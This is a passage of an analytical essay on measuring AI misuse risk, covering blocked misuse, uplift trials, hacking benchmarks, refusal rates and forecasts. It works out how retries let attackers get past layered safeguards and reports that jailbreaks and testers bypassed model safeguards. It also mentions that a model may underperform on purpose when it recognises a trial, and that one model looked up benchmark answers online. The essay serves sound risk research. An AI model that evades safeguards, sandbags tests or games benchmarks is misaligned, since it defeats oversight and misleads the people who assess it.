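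Sharing the details is also risky because, unlike a report about a faulty altimeter, a detailed account of how somebody got round a model's safeguards could help the next attacker. Wei and Heim note this problem for security flaws and say it may apply to AI misuse. Companies therefore have good reason to share the details with each other confidentially and give the public only general descriptions and totals. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* includes a sample report form with fields for the model's version, how much it could do without human input, and which safeguards were in place. A form for blocked misuse would need at least one more field, for what else would have had to go right for the attacker to succeed.

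### Attackers adapt after a block

The most serious objection to treating blocked misuse like a nuclear near miss is that attackers adapt when they are stopped. Repairing a broken valve makes a nuclear plant safer, but someone blocked by an AI company can rephrase the request, open a new account, switch to another company or download a model.

Suppose each of three safeguards independently stops 90% of whatever reaches it. A random fault gets past all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But an attacker can try again. If each try has the same 10% chance of success, the attacker's probability of getting past all three depends on how many tries they have at each.

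| Tries at each safeguard | Chance of getting past all three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 20 | 68% |

An analyst who used the figure for a single try would underestimate a persistent attacker's chances by a factor of almost 700. Even the figure in the last row could be too low, because attackers learn from their failures and tell each other what works. It could also be far too high if a model refuses every version of a request for the same reason, because the tries would then not be independent.

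Retries also distort the count. One determined person with twenty accounts may appear as twenty blocked users. Fewer failures of the same reactor equipment under the same inspections would normally be good news, but a fall in blocked misuse could mean that fewer people are trying, that they have become better at hiding, or that they have moved elsewhere.

The objection is strong against using company figures to estimate a yearly probability of catastrophe. It is weaker against using near misses to find specific hazards, as aviation does. If one company discovers that attackers are splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, other companies can look for the same pattern, which helps even if nobody knows how common it is. The warning has to arrive quickly because it loses value as attackers change their methods. Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign about two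 months after noticing it, which is a long time for other companies to wait if they had no earlier warning.

A criminal who adapts by moving to a weaker model may get worse help, and each new account gives a company another chance to notice. In the table, limiting an attacker to two tries at each safeguard instead of twenty cuts the chance of success from 68% to 0.7%. Retries should raise the risk of a biological attack less than that of a cyberattack, because the attacker would still need a laboratory.

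AI companies can partly measure how much attackers adapt. A company could record how many people come back after it closes their accounts, how soon they return and what they change. If companies compared these records confidentially, they could also spot some of the people who had moved between services. They would still lose track of anyone who switched to a downloaded model.

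## Tests of what models could help an attacker do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave it to only a few large technology companies (IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*). Anthropic based that decision on tests. Incident counts couldn't have informed it, because hardly anyone outside the company had used the model. A test can measure a model's abilities before release, and the result doesn't depend on what journalists report or what a company's monitoring catches.

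Researchers run three main kinds of test. One, the uplift trial, measures how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had.

| Test | Who does the work | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model alone | Share of tasks solved | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Uplift trial | People, some with the model and some without | Difference in success between the groups | Whether those people resemble real attackers |
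| Safeguard test | The model, faced with harmful requests | Share of requests refused | What else an attacker would try |

### Biology on a computer

Frontier models outscore human experts on written biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they beat every expert score on its written tests. The results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that called for creativity.

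Experts write the questions in these tests, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) therefore tested 57 novices. (An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots.) Ten had no scientific background and worked through written tests over two months. The other 47 could program and usually did one longer task each. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

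That is a large effect, but the trial used existing benchmarks, including the virology test on which a model alone already beats experts. A novice could score well by copying the model's answers, which would not work for hands-on laboratory tasks.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

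| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. For the core tasks, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

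Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results, and estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. So the trial is good evidence against anything close to the fourfold effect seen on computer tasks, but it can't distinguish no uplift from a doubling.

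The study also used old models. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis of the participants' chat transcripts by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. The analysis found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

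Novices may have done poorly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by doing laboratory work, or because the chatbot told them to use the wrong materials. A more accurate chatbot might help a lot if the problem was bad advice, but not much if it was a lack of tacit knowledge. The transcripts suggest that bad advice was at least part of the problem. It would take another laboratory trial to find out how much better novices would do with the 2026 models, because they may fail even with accurate advice.

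Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of experience is a weak defence in any case, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. But over 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, but could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

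### Attack plans by 527 novices

Researchers can test a whole plot only as a written plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had 527 people with little relevant training write plans for invented attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased frontier model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model.

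Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. The team counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

| Weapon type | Model-assisted plans in which the instruction was rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver the weapon | Material uplift |
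|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The estimated chances are the lowest of several averages of the experts' judgements. Nobody carried out any part of a plan.

The chemical and radiological rows show why a benchmark can mislead. The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often for both, but the test found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The people with a search engine may have found chemical information of similar quality without the model. A "no" in the last column means only that the improvement did not pass a strict test with 35 to 49 people in each group, so a moderate uplift could have gone undetected.

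The team also had to decide what chance of success was high enough to worry about. It based its thresholds on how often known past attempts had led to attacks, so gaps in the historical record affect the test. If many failed attempts never came to light, the recorded success rate is too high and the thresholds are too lenient.

Amazon responded to the radiological result before release by changing the model's training and its content filters. When the test was repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. An incident count could have led to the same changes only after somebody had attempted an attack.

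A trial's result can depend on the comparison group. The company Reflection ran a small trial with novices, without laboratory work, comparing its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the two. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, but if each new model only has to be about as dangerous as the last, small increases can add up without any trial detecting them.

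### The dispute over Mythos

In hacking, a model can do most of the work itself, so a benchmark of the model alone comes closer to measuring what an attacker could achieve. But people still disagreed about how much difference Mythos Preview had made. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans in its discoveries was unclear. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had made an alarmed video about the model, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he later put the odds that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50".

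In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review separated the skill of finding flaws in software from the skill of exploiting a known flaw, for example to run the attacker's own code on somebody else's computer.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of how well models exploit flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at an early, weaker version of Mythos, or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

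The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. No suitable benchmark existed, so Epoch AI used the number of serious flaws reported across 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for sharing the model, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits, so companies were also searching much harder. Some of the increase may only reflect the extra searching, as with Amazon's reports to the CyberTipline.

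The software project curl offers a cleaner comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and it had been audited so heavily that there may have been little left to find. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Epoch rejected the view that the model's abilities were just hype.

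Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident). This argument is weak because GPT-5.5 had been out for at most about two months. Even if it had raised the rate to one catastrophe a year, there would have been an 85% chance of seeing none in that time.

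### Government tests and later models

The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

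Later models have done much better. The institute built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The security company Irregular found a smaller but still large improvement on its own set of challenges (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

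| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network, 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished | Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 times in 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in 12 |
| Irregular's 226 challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) |

Even a few runs can be informative when they all succeed. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs exclude a true success rate below about 78% at the 95% confidence level. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Cost would hardly limit an attacker who could get the same performance.

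Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution about the result. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A company with alert defenders might catch the same attack in its first hour. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

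OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. But the model solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, so some hard targets were still beyond it.

The institute also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in its "narrow cyber suite" (AI Security Institute). In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as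 well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### Errors in test scores

Capability tests do not depend on press coverage, but they have their own measurement problems. A benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

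Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the answers. NIST, the American standards agency, found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions online in three cases on a 40-task hacking benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which is built from known browser flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of them before (Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). Astra scored 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws dating from June to August 2026 (noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the perfect score as a measure of how Astra would do against unfamiliar targets.

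Other errors make scores too low. The AI Security Institute limits how much text a model can process on each task so that it can compare results over time, and it says this limit understates what the best models can do. A model may also recognise that it is in an uplift trial and perform worse on purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives this as one possible explanation for a dip in the results of Claude Opus 4.6. So a low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to get the model to perform as well as it can.

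### Whether the model refuses

Most capability tests use models with their safeguards switched off. Ordinary users get the safeguarded version, so companies also test how often it refuses harmful requests. Reflection's Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

If ten of 1,000 suspicious-looking requests came from people who meant harm, then at Beam's rates the model would refuse about nine of those ten, along with about 183 harmless requests. About 95% of its refusals would involve people who meant no harm, which is another reason not to use the number of refusals as a count of attempted misuse.

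Safeguards have improved quickly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. But attackers can try again. If five attempts were independent, at least one would get through 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts and runs separate software that looks for abuse, so the refusal rate alone understates the protection. Even so, according to the UK government, the AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system covered in its Frontier AI Trends Report.

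A refusal rate also doesn't show how much downloadable models could help an attacker, because users can remove their safeguards. In the institute's 2025 tests, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and a later comparison found smaller gaps (AI Security Institute). The gap could widen again, since that comparison came before anyone knew whether downloadable models would match Mythos. If it stays at a few months, testing a frontier model with its safeguards switched off shows roughly what attackers will be able to do with downloadable models a few months later. Defenders can use those months to fix their systems.

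### From a score to a number of attacks

None of these tests gives a number of attacks per year. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far biology evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. Even a perfect uplift trial would provide only a multiplier:

extra catastrophes per year = catastrophes per year without the model × (uplift − 1)

If the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 applied to a whole attack, which is a generous assumption, the model would increase the rate of biological catastrophes by 42%. That would add about one every 120 years if they otherwise happened once every 50 years, but about one every 2,400 years if they otherwise happened once every 1,000 years. The same test result is therefore compatible with added risks that differ by a factor of 20, depending on the base rate, which can't be estimated from the trial or from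 a few years without a catastrophe.

The formula also assumes that the same number of people try. Some people might attempt an attack only because a model made it look feasible, and no trial with volunteers can measure that. Volunteers given a fictional attacker's life story are not committed to killing anyone, and they don't have to hide from the police for months. Better technical advice would not have protected most of the plotters in Dahl's data from informants and tip-offs.

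Sceptics can therefore fairly say that a high score rules out only one of several obstacles. A low score is valuable for the same reason. If skilled testers try as hard as they can and still can't get a model to help with an essential step, the other obstacles matter little for judging that model. Anthropic used similar logic in biology when Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a design task. The company called this an early indicator that was "necessary but not sufficient" for the capability it was worried about.

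Hacking and biology differ in how many obstacles remain once an attacker has a capable model. A hacker with a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would need a target, a motive and perhaps $50 for each attempt. Someone with an equally capable biology model would still need a laboratory, materials and weeks of careful work. A jump in hacking scores should therefore increase attacks sooner than a jump in biology scores would.

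Test results can also help an analyst decide how much weight to give earlier years without a catastrophe. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but its successor did every time. The lack of a catastrophe before Astra is therefore very weak evidence about the current risk of attacks of that kind. Earlier years without a biological catastrophe deserve more weight, because the 2025 trial found at most a modest benefit. That weight should fall if a new laboratory trial with current models finds a larger benefit.

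## Expert forecasts and risk models that combine the evidence

To estimate a yearly risk, researchers have to combine capability tests with incident counts, because the tests don't measure how many people will attempt an attack and the counts don't measure how much a new model improves their chances. Some researchers ask experts for an overall judgement, and others build models with a separate estimate for each step of an attack. For large human-caused epidemics, both methods have mostly given central estimates between 0.1% and 1.5% a year, but individual forecasters disagree by a factor of 200 or more.

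### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The researchers asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That threshold is 2,000 times the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of a catastrophe. The researchers then asked how these estimates would change under various assumptions.

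| What the experts assumed | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. These medians imply that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

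Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. At least four months after that result, the institute put a similar question to a panel of 77 forecasters. Their median was still 0.3%, although o3's result might suggest that the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%.

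The two panels and questions were not identical, which may explain some of the difference. People may also answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to match virologists by 2026 may, when asked to imagine it, also imagine much faster progress in everything else. The survey's 1.5% is therefore a poor basis for converting a test score into a risk.

The second survey accompanied the laboratory trial in which novices did no better with AI models than with the internet alone. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the panel to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

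| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about this work, but there were only 17 of them. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

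The forecasts behind those medians varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The question also covered accidental leaks from laboratories, so only part of the estimate concerns misuse.

### How accurate such forecasts are

A forecast that an epidemic has a 0.3% chance of happening each year is almost impossible to check. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. If a year passes without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and one of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, and it would take centuries to find out which forecast was closer.

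Researchers therefore check forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so it doesn't help decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

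The same forecasters badly underestimated AI progress on four mathematics and language benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred, and experts had given it 24.6%. In the laboratory trial, the panel greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices. Because these errors went in opposite directions, an analyst could not use them to decide whether to raise or lower the epidemic forecasts.

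Older forecasts of terrorism are just as hard to judge. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, but the experts may not have meant that sort of attack. Even five years without an attack would not have shown that 50% was wrong.

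The choice of forecasters matters too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that recruited people mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. The respondents tended to be junior and to think an AI catastrophe fairly likely. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. That may not meet the survey's exact definition, but anyone answering a month later would probably have given a higher number.

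### Splitting an attack into steps

A single overall forecast doesn't reveal where two experts disagree. A stepwise model does, because it asks for each part of the risk separately:

expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person × chance of success × harm per success

Different kinds of evidence feed different parts of this formula.

| Part of the model | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
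|---|---|---|
| People who try, and how often | Incident tallies, foiled plots, company logs | Many attempts stay secret |
| Chance of success | Uplift trials, benchmarks, near misses | Volunteers and test networks differ from real attackers and targets |
| Harm per success | Past attacks, insured losses, natural epidemics | There are few very large events to learn from |

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. They used threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk without AI, then asked how each part of the estimate would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. For one of the nine risk models, human experts gave estimates, discussed them and estimated again. To get more estimates, the team also had language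 models play the part of experts. They then used a computer to draw thousands of combinations of values from the resulting ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure in more detail.

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of 2025 raised the expected harm, and no single part of the formula accounted for most of the increase. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The language models often predicted smaller increases in those quantities than the humans did. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method stops working once AI can solve every task in the two benchmarks.

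In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a model of bioterrorism risk from similar parts. The model covers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. Its central estimates are below.

| | Without advanced AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a known virus and carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
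| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–12.75% |

The right-hand column describes a future AI system that passes two tests, one of laboratory help and one of planning help, before safeguards are added. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the added people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to try. The model also assumes that attempts among people without such a doctorate would double once they learned how much AI could help. No capability test can show whether this assumption is right, and without it the model gives a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of roughly 1%.

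Incident counts should help estimate the number of attempts, but they may be far off, as Righetti's example of the poison ricin shows. The public record has about eight American ricin cases this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true number of people who intended to use it was above ten a year. If they are right, the public record is too low by a factor of more than 30. A stepwise model multiplies its parts together, so this error would throw off its final estimate by the same factor.

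Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it. Their apparent agreement with Righetti isn't independent support, because they had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons. The 0.3% from the larger survey isn't independent either, because Righetti helped run that survey and drew on its answers. The reviewers' uncertainty grew as they moved through the model. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the yearly risk and a thousand for the expected deaths.

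Stepwise models help interpret uplift results. Suppose an attack has three steps, with invented chances of success of 50%, 10% and 2%, so the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. An AI model that makes the first step certain raises that chance to only 0.2%, while one that improves the last step from 2% to 20% raises it to 1%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes this point about biology, where a model may help a lot with information while the physical steps remain hard. It adds that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis could turn some physical steps into informational ones. Old estimates of the chance of success at those steps would then be too low, even if no new trial had shown it.

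Some parts of the formula depend on things other than AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the risk of catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, their chance of success and their severity, and argues that more wars not involving great powers would probably increase the expected harm. A company could test its model perfectly and still misjudge the risk because a war had created more people willing to use the model for terrorism.

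### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

A stepwise model covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise regularly.

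American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction, so every insurer estimates losses from the same event.

Separating the two jobs makes sense because someone who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to think it likely. Adding details to a scenario should usually make it less probable, because more things have to go right for the attacker, and a separate underwriter is more likely to notice this. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

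Suppose the writers produce ten scenarios, and the underwriters give each a 0.1% chance per year and a cost of $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year, whereas an estimate based only on past events of this kind would be zero. But if five of the scenarios are versions of the same attack, the total includes that attack five times.

Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model in which it gives better estimates than historical data alone. That result depends on underwriters' ability to price events that have never happened. The forecasting record gives little reason to think anyone can do this precisely, so the proposal is more convincing as a way to find missing scenarios than to get the probabilities right.

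### An update between two rates

The first survey's two main figures can show how much each kind of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose that capability tests leave an analyst undecided between a yearly risk of 0.3% and one of 1.5%, so each has a 50% probability. Then four years pass without an epidemic of the kind in the survey. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence at 1.5% ÷ chance of the evidence at 0.3%)

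If the annual chance of an epidemic is 1.5%, the chance of four years without one is 0.985 to the fourth power, or 94.1%. If the annual chance is 0.3%, the chance of four such years is 98.8%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.95, so four years without an epidemic would move the odds of the higher rate from even to 0.95 to 1, and its probability from 50% to 49%.

The table shows what other evidence would do, starting from 50% each time.

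| Evidence | Probability that the yearly risk is 1.5% |
|---|---|
| 4 years without an epidemic | 49% |
| 50 years without an epidemic | 35% |
| A test result three times as likely if the risk is 1.5% | 75% |
| One epidemic in the first year | 83% |

It would take about 240 years without an epidemic to bring the probability of the higher rate down to 5%. One informative test can change the estimate much more than four years without an epidemic. But the "three times" in the table is a judgement, and an analyst who thought the test result equally likely at both rates would not change the estimate.

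Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice when they update an expert forecast. The experts who gave the survey's 0.3% already knew that no such attack had happened and had probably seen some test results, so an analyst who starts from their figure should update only on what has happened since.

The average of the two rates also barely changes, falling from 0.90% to 0.89% a year over the four years. A government that thought safeguards were worth their cost at the start would have almost no reason to change its mind at the end.

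### Mythos and the record of attacks

Capability tests and incident counts might still support each other if they rose together. Hacking offers the best chance to check this, because Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, and *AI Hacking Incidents* assigns each reported attack to a month.

The list averages about 2 attacks a month in 2024, 7 in 2025 and 17 in 2026 up to 17 November. The average roughly tripled in 2025 and grew about two and a half times in 2026, so the yearly averages show no faster growth in the year of the Mythos announcement. Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking rose much more, from about one a month in 2025 to seven or eight in 2026. This fits the improvement in AI agents, but the rise began before Mythos. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025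 was one such attack.

Yearly averages could hide a jump in April, but the monthly figures are noisy, ranging in 2024 from none in March and November to six in October. If attacks in 2026 arrived independently at a steady 17 a month, the averages before and after the announcement could differ by about five a month by chance alone. Disclosures that add several attacks at once, like the one apparently behind all five entries for February 2024, would allow an even larger difference.

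A clear jump after April would not show that Mythos had caused it. Anthropic had given the model to only a few large companies, so most attackers could not have used it. The announcement may also have led security firms to look harder for signs of AI and reporters to write about what they found. Other models were improving at the same time. A flat record would be just as ambiguous, because attacks can take months to be discovered and companies were using Mythos to find and fix flaws.

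Comparing types of attack within the list would be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks exploiting software flaws rise from 5 to 15 a month while deepfake frauds rise from 5 to 10. Mythos-like skills don't help with deepfakes, so the doubling of frauds roughly shows how much reporting and general AI use have grown. The same growth would take the software attacks from 5 to 10, but wouldn't explain the other 5 a month. Those could be due to Mythos-like skills, or reporters might have become especially interested in software attacks. Evidence of which model the attackers used would be better, but the list names a model for only 119 of its 289 attacks.

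### Demonstrated use or worst cases

People who study terrorism disagree about how much weight to give harms that have not happened. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, approvingly quotes the complaint that many predictions in this field rest on "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Terrorists usually prefer cheap methods that work, because a failed experiment can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade. CSIS therefore expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent and to matter most in propaganda, recruitment and fraud.

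In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a paper for the Hudson Institute, Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view from the record of Islamic State. In June 2025, the group's Afghan and Pakistani branch told supporters that using AI was a personal religious duty, then retracted this. Its advice on chatbots was shallow and included asking them for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Islamic State has also found practical skill hard to replace. Its car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed.

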